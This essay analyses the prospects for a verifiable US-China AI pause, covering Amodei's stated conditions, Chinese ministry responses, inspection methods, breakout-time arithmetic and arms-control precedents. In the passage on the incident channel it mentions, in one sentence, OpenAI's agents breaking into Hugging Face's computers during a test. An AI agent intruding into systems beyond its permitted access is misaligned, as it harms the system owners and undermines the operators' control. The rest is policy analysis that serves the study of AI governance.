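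Most people who want to stop AI altogether also want other countries to stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which says it is mainly asking for an international pause under a treaty that China would have to sign. The objection that China would carry on does not apply if China obeys the treaty, but it would be difficult to get China to sign and to check whether it is complying.

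### What Amodei would accept

In November, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he worried that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

On December 6, he wrote on X that the American industry should not pause alone. But if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", he said, "then yes, we should do it", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thought the chances of achieving such a pause, and especially of keeping it in place for long, were very low, but he thought governments should try.

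Some newspapers slightly overstated this by presenting it as a call for a pause. Amodei still considers a pause unlikely, but he has made clearer when he would want one. A pause that included China would remove his worry about authoritarian states getting ahead, though it would still delay the benefits he expects from AI.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks a global slowdown is more realistic than a pause, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). In his scenario, democracies would slow their own companies and use security and export controls to hold China back. China would limit its own development because advanced AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule. Neither side would have to trust the other, but Chinese leaders would have to see the danger as Amodei expects them to.

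### China's response

The Chinese government has neither accepted nor rejected a pause, but its first reaction was hostile. On September 14, after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

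The next day he was more conciliatory. He said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, and that China supported the United Nations as the main channel for global rules. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also quotes him describing a new version of China's AI safety framework, which the authorities had just released. The framework recommends technical and administrative measures against various risks.

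On December 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown like the one Amodei had described. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the ministry had "noted" the remarks, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. She repeated the call for safeguards and said China supported in-depth discussion and practical cooperation through the UN and other multilateral bodies.

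China has reasons to be wary of a pause. A freeze at current levels would leave its companies in second place. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while negotiating with China, so China would accept limits on AI without getting the chips it wants. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's idea of a pause depends on laboratories in several countries stopping together under verification, which makes both the United States and China essential. The commentary also presents the company's safety statements as part of its long-term positioning.

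A shared limit on training compute might suit China better than a freeze, because Chinese companies could catch up to the limit while American ones waited there. The United States would lose its lead, which is what Trump objects to. Negotiators would have to find terms that both sides preferred to continuing the race, such as relaxing some chip controls in return for inspections.

### What the 2026 talks settled

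Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice that autumn. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, but the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". Trump prefers this name for AI in general, so the talks are not limited to systems more capable than humans.

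The incident channel could be useful in an emergency. If agents from an American company broke into Chinese computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, officials could use it to explain quickly that it was not a deliberate attack. But neither statement included a limit on training or a right to inspect anything.

At the Shenzhen meeting in November, Xi asked for closer coordination on safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

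### How could each country check the other?

An agreement would probably begin with each country giving the other a list of its large data centres, with their locations, owners, power supplies, and the number and type of chips in each. Each country would then check the other's list for mistakes and omissions. Satellites can photograph buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images can show whether a site is giving off heat. Electricity records can reveal a large customer that is missing from the list. Inspectors could visit the listed sites and ask to see suspicious unlisted ones.

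Inspectors could also compare the number of chips that went into a country with the number they can find. Suppose sales and factory records show two million advanced chips. Inspectors count 1.94 million at declared sites and see proof that another 30,000 broke and were destroyed, which leaves 30,000 missing. Bad record-keeping may explain some of the gap. But if all the missing chips were running in one place, they would draw roughly 41 megawatts, assuming they used as much power per chip as the Colossus 1 cluster, so analysts would know what size of hidden site to look for. For China, the count would have to include chips made in its own factories, and inspectors would need access to those factories too.

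Interviews could uncover training jobs that inspectors would miss when they visit a building. Engineers know whether their company is running a large training job, so inspectors could question several of them separately and compare the answers. The main difficulty is that engineers may be afraid to talk, because an employee who disclosed a secret government project could go to prison in either country. An agreement could require both governments to protect such witnesses, and perhaps to let them move abroad with their families.

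*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups these ideas into six layers of verification. One is security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips or their equipment, which could record network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through measures such as whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so a government that had secretly altered its chips would still have to avoid detection by the separate devices and keep its engineers quiet.

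Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. They caution that many of the monitoring devices this would require do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. The devices are harder to build because they have to show that a data centre is not running a forbidden training job without exposing the company's weights, its customers' messages or military secrets. Each country would also worry that the other had hidden a spying tool in the devices, so they might have to build the devices together or let each country take samples apart.

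The table gives a rough idea of how soon each check could begin if both governments cooperated.

| Check | Could begin within | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Days or weeks | Misses small sites |
| Declarations of large data centres | Weeks | A government may leave sites out |
| Inspected power-off | Weeks | Stops useful services too |
| Interviews with staff | Weeks, once both sides agree on access | Witnesses may be afraid |
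| Full count of chips | Months | Poor records and smuggled chips |
| Permanent inspectors at large sites | Months | Exposes commercial secrets |
| Monitoring devices attached to equipment | A year or more | Largely untested against governments |
| Secure monitoring inside new chips | Several years | Does not cover older chips |

A government in a hurry would have to rely on the cruder methods. The AI Futures Project expects that without preparation, both countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips at first, because neither could check what the other's chips were doing. With better equipment for checking, they could keep using the chips to serve customers during the pause. Much of the economic cost of an emergency agreement therefore depends on whether engineers build and test that equipment beforehand.

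### A draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe an agreement that the United States, China and other countries might sign. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. It would require monitoring of smaller but still substantial runs, and would allow existing models to stay in use if they were safe.

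The draft would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. This is a strict rule, since a university department can easily own that many. The agreement would ban some research as well, including work on more efficient training and on methods that would make violations harder to detect.

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but that there was no political will to do so. They also warned that advances in AI could weaken the plan. Kaplan has since said that several leading Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which strengthens the case for a low limit but also means each country would give up more by accepting one.

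### Breakout time and inspections

An agreement can work even if cheating is possible, as long as other countries can notice it and respond in time. Nuclear negotiators use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb after deciding to break its promises. The 2015 deal between Iran and six major powers aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Under the deal, Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage and accepted regular inspections.

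For AI, breakout time is how long a violator would need to pass the agreed limit:

breakout time = preparation + operations still needed ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip)

Inspections then have to be frequent enough to leave time for a response:

longest gap between inspections = breakout time − time to confirm the violation − time to respond

Suppose the agreed limit for a training run is 10^26 operations, and a government secretly diverts 20,000 chips to one. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, together they perform 8 × 10^18 and reach the limit in about 145 days. If preparing the site takes another 30 days, the breakout time is 175 days. The other country needs perhaps 60 days to confirm its suspicions and 30 days to respond. Inspectors must therefore visit at least every 85 days to leave enough time for a response, even if the violation begins just after a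 visit.

This assumes that every visit would uncover the violation. If each visit independently had a 50 percent chance of doing so, four visits in those 85 days would have about a 94 percent chance of catching it. Inspectors would then have to visit about every three weeks.

Small changes in the circumstances can make periodic inspections useless:

| Situation | Breakout time | Longest gap between inspections |
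|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chips | 609 days | 519 days |
| 20,000 chips | 175 days | 85 days |
| 100,000 chips | 59 days | None short enough |
| 20,000 chips and a saved run that is 80 percent complete | 59 days | None short enough |
| 20,000 chips and methods six times as efficient | 54 days | None short enough |

In the last three rows, the violator finishes before the others can respond, even if they notice on the first day. To prevent this, governments would have to lower the limit, reduce the number of chips that anyone could divert, or prepare a faster response. Permanent monitoring could shorten the time it takes to confirm a violation, but governments would still have to decide how to respond.

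The efficiency gain in the example could happen in one year at the central estimate of algorithmic progress. An agreement that initially allowed inspections every 85 days could therefore become unenforceable within a year, even if both countries kept the same number of chips. Limiting the number of chips a violator could divert to about 3,300, down from 20,000, would restore the original breakout time.

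These calculations also help explain the strict rules proposed by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen chips would take almost five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, so a single unmonitored cluster of that size poses little danger. But a government that connected a thousand such clusters could in principle reach the limit in less than two days. Inspectors would have to look for hidden connections and unusually large numbers of small clusters, as well as large buildings.

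Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for a bomb. Physicists know fairly precisely how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how many computing operations it takes to train a dangerous model. A more capable AI system can also speed up work on the next one, whereas enriching some uranium doesn't make the rest easier to enrich. Negotiators should therefore allow a wide margin. If they aimed for a breakout time of three years and their estimate was three times too long, they would still have a year.

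Iran could also send its uranium to Russia and no longer have it, but an inspector could not be sure that a company handing over a checkpoint hadn't kept a copy. In an agreement between governments that distrust each other, it is safest to assume that any existing model could be the starting point for a violation.

### Deterrence and earlier arms control

Detection helps only if the violator expects consequences. The simplest threat is that the other country could resume its own training, which needs no new treaty. It could also cut off chip supplies or impose sanctions. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, countries could even use force to stop a prohibited project.

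Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain countries without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to dominating its rivals through AI should expect them to disrupt its project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat works best against a large, visible site and would work poorly against a project spread over many buildings. It could also start a war if one side misjudged how far the other had got.

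The AI Futures Project also warns that, under a long agreement, the compute overhang would let a country that left advance extremely fast. The group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" so that neither country could gain this advantage by leaving. Each government would need great confidence in the arrangement before it put hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars at risk.

The United States and the Soviet Union showed that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. Under a treaty they signed in 1987, they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for years. They agreed to this while aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. But missiles are large and easy to count, and neither country's civilian economy depended on them. AI chips have many peaceful uses, and most belong to private companies.

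The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more discouraging precedent. It banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of that work took place in laboratories that could pass for medical research centres. AI research would be even easier to disguise, because a small team can develop a better training method on a few ordinary-looking computers. Rival countries could therefore verify a ban on very large training runs much more confidently than a ban on research that makes such runs unnecessary.
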